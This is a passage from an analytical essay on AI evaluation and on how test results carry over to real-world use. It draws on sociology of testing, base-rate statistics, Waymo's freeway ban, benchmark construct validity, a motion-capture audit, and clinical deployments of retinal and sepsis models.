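In an earlier draft, Pinch and his co-authors treated the trial as an experiment and largely neglected a second account, which they later gave more weight. Wickings had said in an interview that he disliked the word "experimenting" and was learning the conditions under which such a system might succeed. On this account, the turmoil was part of what he was studying, so he did not have to explain it away. Pinch and his co-authors treat the experiment and the learning exercise as two "rhetorics" that Wickings and his supporters used on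 different occasions, and do not say which description is right. A minister deciding whether to extend the scheme would need to settle that question, because lessons about how to introduce a budget system are not evidence that it changes what doctors spend. Wickings's team could have avoided much of the difficulty by stating beforehand which events would make the trial uninformative.

### Missiles, and a circle

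The same kind of argument can also be used against a successful test. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at the Marshall Islands, and used the results to estimate how accurate they would be in a war. Donald MacKenzie found that supporters of crewed bombers disputed these estimates because test flights over the Pacific differed from flights in a nuclear war. For instance, a missile bound for the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic, and gravity varies differently along that route. The bomber lobby had an obvious interest in the missiles being inaccurate, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

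Pinch and his co-authors wondered whether this way of criticizing a successful test was peculiar to nuclear missiles, which engineers test exhaustively but nobody has used. It has since become a standard complaint about AI benchmarks. Unlike these missiles, AI systems are in use, so researchers can collect the missing evidence, for example in field tests like those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

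Collins described a difficulty he called the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and in the early 1970s other laboratories ran their own detectors and found none. To decide whose detector was good, physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they needed a good detector to find that out. In general, people recognise a good test by whether it gives the right result, which they have to learn from a good test.

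In practice, people can escape the regress in several ways. They can calibrate an instrument with a signal they already understand, as Weber's critics did, though this assumes that the unknown signal would behave like the known one. They can compare instruments that work differently and are unlikely to share a fault. Often they can wait for the outcome, as when a forecast of rain is checked against the next day's weather, though this doesn't work for a nuclear missile. None of these methods is infallible, but the regress is a serious obstacle only where all of them are weak.

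As Noortje Marres and David Stark explain in *Put to the Test* (2020), MacKenzie held that logic and reality do not fully explain why people routinely accept test results as fact, and that convention, meaning the agreed practices of accredited experts, explains the rest. Marres and Stark reply that the public now questions expertise too widely for sociologists to take its authority for granted. Janet Vertesi's study of a NASA planetary probe, which they introduce in their preface to the special issue of the same name, adds that the organisation running a test may itself be unsettled, so testing the probe also tests the organisation.

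Convention explains why experts stop arguing about a test, but it does not show that they reached the right conclusion. NASA's managers had agreed procedures for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to fly, and they still misjudged it. A buyer or regulator can rely on a convention to the extent that the experts' past projections have come true.

### Can statistics do the work?

A statistician might find all this unnecessarily gloomy. Test conditions and conditions of use often differ, but if the differences are known, one can calculate their effect. Medical screening is the textbook example. Suppose an AI system detects a disease with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. The chance that a positive result is right also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

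chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A positive result from the same system is right 50% of the time at 10% prevalence, but only about 8% of the time at 1%. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can therefore quickly correct a figure measured elsewhere, without a sociological analysis.

This is a good reply to many casual complaints that a test took place "out of context". But the hospital has to know whom its staff will test, and introducing the system may change that. For example, a clinic might test 1,000 patients a year, all with clear symptoms, of whom 10% have the disease. If the new system is quick and cheap, doctors might start using it on an additional 4,000 patients with vague symptoms, of whom 1% have the disease.

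| Patients tested | Number | With the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Vague symptoms | 4,000 | 40 | 36 | 396 | 8% |
| All | 5,000 | 140 | 126 | 486 | 21% |

The clinic now has 486 false alarms to follow up instead of 90. The formula gives the right answer once someone enters the new prevalence, but it could not have been used to predict how the doctors would behave, which someone who knew the clinic might have foreseen.

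The calculation also holds sensitivity fixed, but patients with vague symptoms may have milder disease, which is harder to detect. If the system finds only 60% of their cases, the clinic misses 26 people with the disease in total instead of 14. The share of positive results that are correct falls only from 21% to 19%, so a manager who monitored only that share would see little sign of the extra missed cases.

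Statisticians can also estimate sensitivity separately for mild and severe cases, and Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal conditions under which a result from one population carries over to another. An analyst who uses their method has to state which causes differ between the two populations and which stay the same. This puts the judgement of similarity in writing, where others can inspect it, which is a real improvement on leaving it to a manager's instinct. The mathematics then shows what follows from that judgement, but the grounds for it have to come from outside the method.

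More data from the same source will not necessarily reveal a mistake either. Marres and Stark recount how Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used dating-site photographs in 2017 to argue that a neural network could predict sexual orientation from a face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell then asked 8,000 Americans whether they wore glasses or eyeshadow or had a beard, among other things. The three researchers argued that the network was picking up how people present themselves in dating photographs. If so, it could have scored just as well on a million more photographs from the same sites and still have failed on passport pictures.

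Some claims take less work to carry over from a test to real use. For example, if a model cannot perform a task even with expert help, there is less reason to worry that ordinary users will get it to do so.

### Tests that change the street

The clinic's doctors changed their behaviour because a tool had arrived. Marres and Stark go further and argue that "today's tests directly and deliberately modify the social environment", whereas earlier field tests mostly took a setting as the testers found it. One of their examples is the navigation app Waze. When a traffic jam forms, they write, the app diverts most drivers but sends a few into the jam to measure it, so those few are test subjects as well as users.

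Another of their examples is street trials of driverless vehicles, which Marres studied on open roads in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. Engineers designed the trials to evaluate vehicles and road users, and she argues that they can also test society. The trials also served as exercises in public engagement and attracted counter-experiments. The artist James Bridle trapped an autonomous car by laying a circle of salt around it. A test vehicle may also send its observations to a data centre, and a city may install "smart" traffic lights, which makes the street part of the test equipment.

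Engineers can make real use resemble a test by changing the conditions of use, which complicates projecting from one to the other. If a city fits its junctions with signals that communicate with cars, a good result from a street with such signals will carry over to those junctions, but it may not carry over to a town without them. An assessor who reads "tested on public roads" therefore has to ask what changes the testers or the city made to the roads.

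Marres and Stark overstate how new it is for tests to transform their surroundings. Their own example, nuclear testing, shows that older tests did so on an enormous scale. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945, contaminated corn husks on a farm in Indiana, and packaging made from the husks fogged photographic film in New York State. Children born in 1954, after years of further tests, had four times as much radioactive strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1951. Engineers now intend such changes and use them to collect data, which may be new. But tests still reach the world by accident too. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some cybersecurity tests of AI models had reached real systems by mistake.

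Marres and Stark also say that, for sociologists, what a test leads to matters more than its results. That is a reasonable research programme, and it brought the baby teeth into the account. But a passenger deciding whether to get into a driverless car still needs to know what the test found.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, should be an easy case for projection, because its evidence comes from real use. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Few AI systems have a record of real use anywhere near as large. The company says its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. Together, the 82% and 841 figures imply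 that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to give more than half a million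 rides a week on other streets.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. In a version of its safety page with data up to December 2025, Waymo says its human comparison rates are for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Citing the 82% in favour of freeway driving therefore applies it to roads with higher speeds and different hazards. A crash rate also counts only harm that has occurred, whereas the DMV was acting on harm that could occur if a car drove among road workers at speed. A car can make that mistake several times without hitting anyone, and none of those mistakes will count towards the crash rate.

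Breaking Waymo's record down by type of road and hazard would help, and the company's analysts take this seriously, since they chose surface streets for the comparison. But they need enough encounters with each hazard to learn anything about it, and construction closures are rare compared with ordinary driving. Road crews also set closures up differently from one site to the next.

Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Sataua reports that Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrections and brought the rides back gradually from late July. In Pinch's terms, the company had moved from retrospective testing to a new projection, that the corrected software would handle closures it had not yet encountered. The DMV said that the cars kept entering active construction zones despite the changes. Waymo had made the corrections because of construction zones, so overlooking them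 cannot explain the failure.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those 270 million miles. It is reasonable to assume that most of what worked before an update still works, and to test whatever the update was likely to affect. Otherwise a company would lose its evidence every time it fixed a fault. But that assumption is also a projection, from one version of the software to the next. Reimer also notes that remote staff help cars that run into difficulty, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. If the company expanded faster than it hired these staff, the old figures would become a poorer guide, even if the software stayed the same.

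Waymo calls its crash figures "retrospective validation" and says it judges whether its system is ready using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California's restriction will last until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and regulators will have to judge whether the cars will perform as well with no one in the driver's seat.

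## Ground truth, validity and audits without an agreed right answer

Waymo and California's regulators disagree about how far a crash record applies to freeways, but they can usually agree on whether a crash happened. In many AI tests, the right answer is harder to settle. Before scoring a tool that detects tumours or abusive comments, somebody has to decide which scans show a tumour and which comments are abusive. Ground truth is the set of measurements or labels that people accept as correct and score a system against. If it contains errors, a high score may show only that the system's outputs match those errors.

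### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things that no instrument can detect directly, such as ideology and democracy. They call these constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to a model's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, which researchers have to infer from the answers to many questions. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept.

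Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test generative AI face the same problem as social scientists. They adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

1. *The background concept* is the whole range of things people mean by a word. For "toxicity" these include threats, slurs, bullying and perhaps swearing among friends.
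2. *The systematised concept* is an explicit definition, chosen for a purpose, that connects the word to something observable.
3. *The measurement instrument* is the procedure that puts the definition into practice, such as guidelines for human annotators or a trained classifier.
4. *The measurements* are the numbers that come out.

Toxicity is a good example because researchers mostly measured it with one free tool for nearly ten years. That tool, Perspective API, gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool and identified problems at every level below the first.

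Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. But Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Annotators could label a rude joke toxic even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away, although it would not meet the published definition. The classifier learned from these labels, scored each text without the surrounding conversation, and processed only the first 501 characters.

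The scores are also hard to interpret because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%, so a researcher who counted every comment with that score as toxic would be wrong about five times out of six.

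Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who objects that "toxic" should not cover reclaimed slurs disputes the definition, while someone who notices the slip from "both" to "either" accepts the definition but disputes the instrument. Wallach and colleagues also want people without technical training to take part in debates about definitions. For example, disabled people might point out that a definition of demeaning text omits text that calls them "inspirational".

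Annotators' views also affect the labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people, in which young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Tuning classifiers to individuals improved accuracy by 86% on average. This suggests that some of the tools' apparent errors reflected disagreement among people.

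### Seven kinds of validity

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, which they call lenses. The examples in the last column apply them to toxicity scores.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and the results look reasonable | Threats should score higher than thank-you notes |
| Content | Whether the definition covers what matters and the instrument follows it | Annotators should apply both of Jigsaw's conditions |
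| Convergent | Whether results resemble those of validated instruments for the same or a similar concept | Scores should agree with those of a validated classifier |
| Discriminant | Whether results differ from those for different concepts | Scores should not simply track negative sentiment |
| Hypothesis | Whether results bear out what people already know about the concept | Texts that attract complaints should score higher |
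| Predictive | Whether results predict something related but separate | Scores should help predict which comments moderators remove |
| Consequential | What the measuring does to people | A filter should not silence people who write about themselves |

Perspective did poorly on several of these. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it named an identity. When researchers compared the tool with human coding of incivility in congressional tweets, its best F1 score was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of uncivil tweets found, and a perfect score is 1.) But incivility and toxicity are different concepts, so the low score doesn't show how well the tool measured toxicity.

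Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark changed.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 LLM benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly less than half had no reported validation. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) finds that, among researchers who use language models as measuring instruments, those who do validate their results rely mostly on convergent validity.

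Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that gave unusable rankings, and tested whether the rest ranked the models similarly. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other.

Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often failed this check. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other. Benchmarks that used an LLM as judge tended to produce similar rankings. Once the researchers controlled for scoring method, benchmarks for the same concept no longer produced more similar rankings than benchmarks for different concepts.

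The clearest example is BBQ, a widely used bias test. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it is careless. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, and an improvement in it may be evidence only of better reasoning.

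The finding about reasoning and knowledge may mean only that models that reason well also tend to know a lot. Two traits can be correlated and still be measured separately, as arm length and height are. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, and that safety concepts may have several parts that need not vary together. They also had no validated benchmark to compare the others against, so they can identify benchmarks that disagree but usually can't tell which one is wrong.

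### Ground truth as something people make

STS scholars approach the same difficulty by studying how people produce the labels. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, take the term "ground-truthing" from the STS scholar Florian Jaton, who uses it for the work of defining a problem and deciding what the inputs and correct outputs should be. They argue that people construct every ground truth, and that different choices would have led to a different one.

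In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. The new model had an easier task, since confusing two similar terrains no longer counted as an error if both fell in one class. Which labels are better depends on the use. People choosing a rover's landing site, for instance, would have to decide which terrains they need to tell apart.

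Measurement theorists can accept nearly all of this. They too want researchers to document their choices, and Wallach and colleagues insist that a measure validated in one context needs checking again in the next. Högberg and colleagues make much the same point about projection with the term "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a given context.

Wallach and colleagues want researchers to settle a definition and then check whether the labels fit it, so that they can measure better. STS scholars instead ask how people came to accept the labels, for example whose radiologists they trusted and what they could afford. They also doubt that the definition is finished when labelling begins, because annotators and engineers often work out what a label means as they go. Wallach and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect researchers to revise the definition when they run into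 practical problems.

Högberg and colleagues write that all our "truths" are constructed, which goes further than their examples. One example is a 1981 benchmark that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and nobody recorded which ones they were. The compilers constructed that class, but their decision did not affect whether a mushroom was poisonous. Högberg and colleagues ask whether the choice introduced errors, which it could do only if whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on its label. As with the claim that a system works, it is enough to hold the weaker thesis that people choose what to record and how, and that the record can be mistaken.

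Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and comparing a model's results on each. This would show how much a score depends on the labels, though not which labels to use.

### Symmetry and the contextual audit

*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a system when people have no agreed ground truth. It borrows the rule of symmetry from the sociologist David Bloor, who proposed it in 1976 as part of his "strong programme" for studying scientific knowledge. Freedman (2005) lists the programme's four principles: sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs (causality), study true and false beliefs alike (impartiality), explain both with the same kinds of cause (symmetry), and apply these principles to sociology itself (reflexivity).

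Freedman calls the programme "exclusively descriptive" because it aims only to explain why people believe what they do. Auditors have to assess a system, so Harvey and colleagues adapt the rule. In their version, the auditor treats each of two measuring methods as provisionally correct, considers what would follow, and examines how people came to trust each one.

They combine symmetry with a "contextual audit", which examines measurements within the practices that produce them. Auditors often test a system on ready-made or synthetic data, and may learn little about how people use it. Harvey and colleagues cite a study which found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so an audit of its predictions alone would be a poor guide to what happened in court. In a contextual audit, the auditor first observes and interviews users and reads the system's documentation and history.

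Their case study is motion capture, which animators use to turn a performer's movements into those of a digital figure. Software infers a skeleton from markers on the performer's body. The table gives their five questions and shortened versions of their answers for motion capture and for a tape measure.

| Question | Motion capture | Tape measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the method capture and infer? | It captures markers on the body and infers the skeleton's position and motion | It captures distances between landmarks on the body and infers body segments |
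| 2. How does the body become legible to it? | People place markers as a body model requires, and cameras locate them | Measurers find landmarks with the help of public health guides |
| 3. How do people establish ground truth, now and in the past? | Early researchers dismembered corpses or put pins in living people's bones; later ones mostly compared new systems with existing ones | Anthropologists chose landmarks to study human variation, and criminal investigators and eugenicists later used them; measurers now follow US government guides |
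| 4. What does that ground truth assume? | Standard landmarks, based on mostly male subjects, and a standard amount of soft tissue | Standard landmarks that are equally easy to find on every body |
| 5. What harm could follow in this use? | Games and films may misrepresent people who are not male or not thin | Worse measurements of people far from the average may reinforce eugenic ideas |

### Forty-one markers and a tape

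Harvey and colleagues worked at a New York University studio where 24 infrared cameras surround a stage. They chose creative work, where a bad measurement puts nobody in danger, but noted that such equipment is often adopted in healthcare. Microsoft's Kinect, for example, began as a game controller and became the basis for home rehabilitation tools.

In 2023 the researchers trained with the studio's practitioners for a day and then spent two weeks measuring people. The practitioners calibrated the cameras carefully but judged the results by eye. They trusted a skeleton that "look[ed] right" and recalibrated when necks grew too long or limbs twisted. This check would miss any error too small to look odd, so the researchers decided to test the lengths of body segments.

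They had no undisputed lengths to test against. Shoulder width, for example, could mean the length of the collarbone or the straight-line distance between the shoulder blades. They therefore used a tape measure as a second instrument and treated neither instrument as the truth.

Twenty-four people took part, 13 women and 11 men, with heights from 153 to 193 cm and weights from 45.5 to 115.5 kg. Twelve of them returned about a month later. Two researchers measured each person with the tape, and the team then attached 41 markers to a close-fitting suit. Participants stood with their arms out to the sides, then performed everyday movements such as squatting and carrying a weight. The lengths came from the first ten frames, when participants were standing still, so they do not show whether the skeleton stays accurate in motion.

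For each body part, the researchers tested whether the difference between the tape and the cameras changed with the average of the two readings, the session, or the person's weight, sex or body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height). They called a measurement reliable if none of these relationships was statistically significant. The analysis extends a method that the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland developed for comparing medical instruments. That method already gives neither instrument priority, so symmetry mainly added an inquiry into each instrument's origins and the assumptions behind it.

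The results were as follows:

- *Time.* Motion capture gave consistent readings a month apart, except for wingspan and shoulder breadth, where the difference between sessions grew with the size of the measurement. The relationship between the tape and the cameras did not change significantly.
- *Body size.* The tape and the cameras disagreed more about shoulder breadth as the average breadth got smaller, whichever other variables the researchers included. For standing height, the difference grew with height and BMI and shrank with weight, but only in models that included both BMI and weight. The other lengths showed no significant pattern.
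- *Sex.* The researchers found no significant differences.

The height result is weaker than it looks. The height effect compares people of different heights who have the same weight and BMI, but no such people can exist, because weight and BMI together determine height. The effects of BMI and weight also nearly cancel out. At the study's median height of 171 cm, one more point of BMI means about 2.9 kg more weight. In the model without sex, the extra BMI raises the predicted difference by 2.57, while the extra weight lowers it by 2.65.

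The shoulder result is more robust, but it does not necessarily mean that either instrument measures narrow shoulders badly. A similar pattern appears when one instrument's readings vary more than the other's, for instance because measurers did not always find the same point on the shoulder. The tape also ran across the back, while the software calculated a straight line between two points on its inferred skeleton. In the terms of the four-level framework, the instruments used slightly different definitions of shoulder breadth, which may explain some of the disagreement.

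The lack of a difference by sex is not much reassurance either. With only 24 people, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Under the researchers' definition of "reliable", an even smaller study would probably have found more measurements reliable. One man measured most of the male participants and one woman most of the female ones, so the measurers' habits could have hidden a difference. Harvey and colleagues stress that their results are exploratory. They also point out that they were inexperienced operators, so the audit tested them as well as the system.

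### Can a system fail a symmetrical audit?

One could object that Harvey and colleagues describe how the motion-capture system behaves but not how it should behave, and an audit needs both. They do not say whether the system is good enough, and a regulator can do little with the finding that its measurements sometimes differ from those taken with a tape measure.

They concede much of this, saying that their results neither endorse nor condemn either instrument, that they have identified nothing the manufacturer must fix, and that an audit meant to confirm a fault may need a more explicit ground truth. In their view, symmetry is valuable because it shows where to look next. They suggest testing people with narrow shoulders and larger bodies, and investigating both instruments. An auditor who took the tape as the truth would have blamed the software for every disagreement, when the cause might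 have been the participants' posture during the tape measurement.

That is a good defence of symmetry as a first step. But the objection leaves out cases where a system can be shown to fail without any ground truth. An adult's upper arm does not change length in a month, so if an instrument gives two very different readings of the same arm a month apart, at least one must be wrong.

It is harder for a system to pass, because two instruments can agree and both be wrong, especially if they share an assumption. Both of these rely on people finding standard landmarks through soft tissue. A pass also requires a tolerance, which depends on the purpose. A game studio might accept a three-centimetre error that would make the measurements useless to a physiotherapist. Altman and Bland's original method estimates a range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two instruments, so that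 users can decide whether the range is narrow enough for their purpose. Harvey and colleagues looked for patterns in the differences and set no tolerance.

Auditors can sometimes find out the truth about a skeleton. Harvey and colleagues mention X-rays, which they could not easily use. A clinic would still have to choose which distance to call shoulder breadth, but an X-ray could then help show which instrument measured it more accurately. Auditors could then stop treating the instruments symmetrically, which they had done to avoid trusting the wrong one too early. They will never have a comparable check for toxicity, so they have to choose a definition and defend it for a particular use.

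### Benchmarks as theories of an ability

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark commits its users to a theory of what the ability being tested is. People who worry about validity often take that theory for granted and ask how well the benchmark measures the ability. Someone who designs a test of learning, for example, has to decide what would count as evidence of learning. If the test rewards improvement on fixed tasks, its users are in effect treating learning as improvement on fixed tasks.

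Kalaitzidis holds that a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. Kalaitzidis applies this standard to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously from the world. They suggest comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of exposure the system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures through its earlier training, without the real-time correction from its surroundings that is essential to learning according to some of the traditions behind the proposal. A better test would be to interrupt that feedback and see whether learning suffers.

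Much of the thinking about validity is older than AI benchmarks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from psychology. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations, so testers need a theory of those relations. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked whether evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. Denny Borsboom held that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores.

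Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Kalaitzidis demands a mechanism, which is close to Borsboom's account and has the same problem.

The newer part of Kalaitzidis's argument is that a feedback loop can change what a benchmark is meant to measure. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it, assumes that this target stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. Kalaitzidis argues that as developers build systems to do well on a reasoning benchmark, people gradually come to mean by "reasoning" whatever the benchmark rewards. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, likewise argues that benchmarks shape what models appear to be.

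Perspective is better evidence of such a loop than the proposal on autonomous learning. Developers used it both to filter the text on which they trained models and to grade the models afterwards. If it wrongly marked harmless sentences about being gay as toxic, the filter would remove them from the training text, and the model would probably write fewer of them and get a better toxicity score as a result. Branford and Kraft describe how a benchmark that relies on Perspective became the accepted standard for toxicity. Researchers in the field still caught many of the tool's mistakes by comparing it with human judgements, which counts against Kalaitzidis's argument that the limits of a dominant approach are invisible from within it.

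For assurance, how a system reaches its answers matters mainly because it can give a buyer grounds to expect good answers in conditions that nobody has tested. Kalaitzidis says the method should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanisms. *The Evaluation Trap* applies the method to one proposal but does not report such a comparison.

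## How the place of use changes whether a system works

Several researchers have studied AI systems in workplaces whose conditions the developers had not tested. Their studies are the main evidence for the first step of the sociotechnical argument, that whether a system works depends on its purpose and use. The best-known studies concern systems introduced between 2016 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they still show at least four ways a workplace can change a system's results.

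### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so nurses in Thai clinics photograph diabetic patients' eyes. A specialist, usually at another site, then decides whether the patient needs an examination. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for an answer. Google built a deep-learning system that could detect this retinal damage with about 90% accuracy and give a result during the visit.

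Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics while a separate study measured the system's accuracy. The designers had set the system to reject any photograph below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also relied on remote servers, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

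An accuracy figure can hide how often a system gives no answer. Suppose the system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 90% of those it accepts. Of every 100 patients, 72 get a right answer, 8 get a wrong one and 20 get none. The reported accuracy is still 90%, because it leaves out the 20 patients who got no answer.

The model behaved as its designers intended, and rejecting a dark photograph may well be safer than returning an unreliable result. Some nurses believed that rejected photographs showed no disease, but they may have been wrong, since Beede and colleagues found that nurses' skill at reading the images varied. The system's results changed because the clinics changed its inputs, which Raji and colleagues would probably call a post-deployment failure.

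The study had no comparison clinics, so it can't show whether patients were worse off than under the old system, which had long waits. It also doesn't show that the technology was unsuitable for Thailand. In a later study in the national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 79.2% of the system's positive results and 95.5% of its negative results were right, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for retina specialists. Google helped fund that study, which also concluded that anyone introducing such a system on a large scale must take workflows and local conditions into account.

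### Sepsis alerts, and the nurses who passed them on

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly damage organs. No single test confirms it, and doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so a coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5. At the alert level examined, the model flagged 18% of stays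 but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Much of the difference from Epic's figure came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. But a hospital buys such a model to warn doctors of cases they have not yet noticed, and the Michigan definition is better for that purpose.

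Duke University Hospital developed its own system, Sepsis Watch, and introduced it in its emergency department in November 2018. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, studied the preparations through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Clinicians worried about "alarm fatigue", because nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system. Duke therefore assigned rapid response nurses, who already monitored patients across the hospital, to watch the new system. When the system flagged a patient as high risk, a nurse would phone the senior doctor in the emergency department.

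This reversed the usual chain of command, and many of the nurses had never worked with the doctors they were calling. Hao (2023) reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that the nurses made one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy, and that head nurses held pizza parties to build support for the system. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts "repair work" and argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue them. The project team had planned for nurses to make the calls, but the nurses had to work out for themselves how to persuade doctors to listen.

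Staff at Duke believed that Sepsis Watch reduced deaths, but the evidence at the time was anecdotal. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the hospital's account of the project, gave no data on clinical effects. Elish and Watkins describe in detail what the nurses did, but they don't show how well the system would have worked without them. Comparing Duke with Michigan doesn't answer this either, because the two hospitals used different models, and good communication would not have helped with the cases that Epic's model at Michigan never flagged.

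Elish doubted that developers could build a system in one place and simply introduce it in another, and the Duke team warned that each new setting would need its own validation. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes its performance across health systems as strong but adds that this is uncommon for sepsis models. The model can therefore predict well in a new health system, but each hospital still has to arrange for someone to act on the predictions.

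### Social workers who overruled a score

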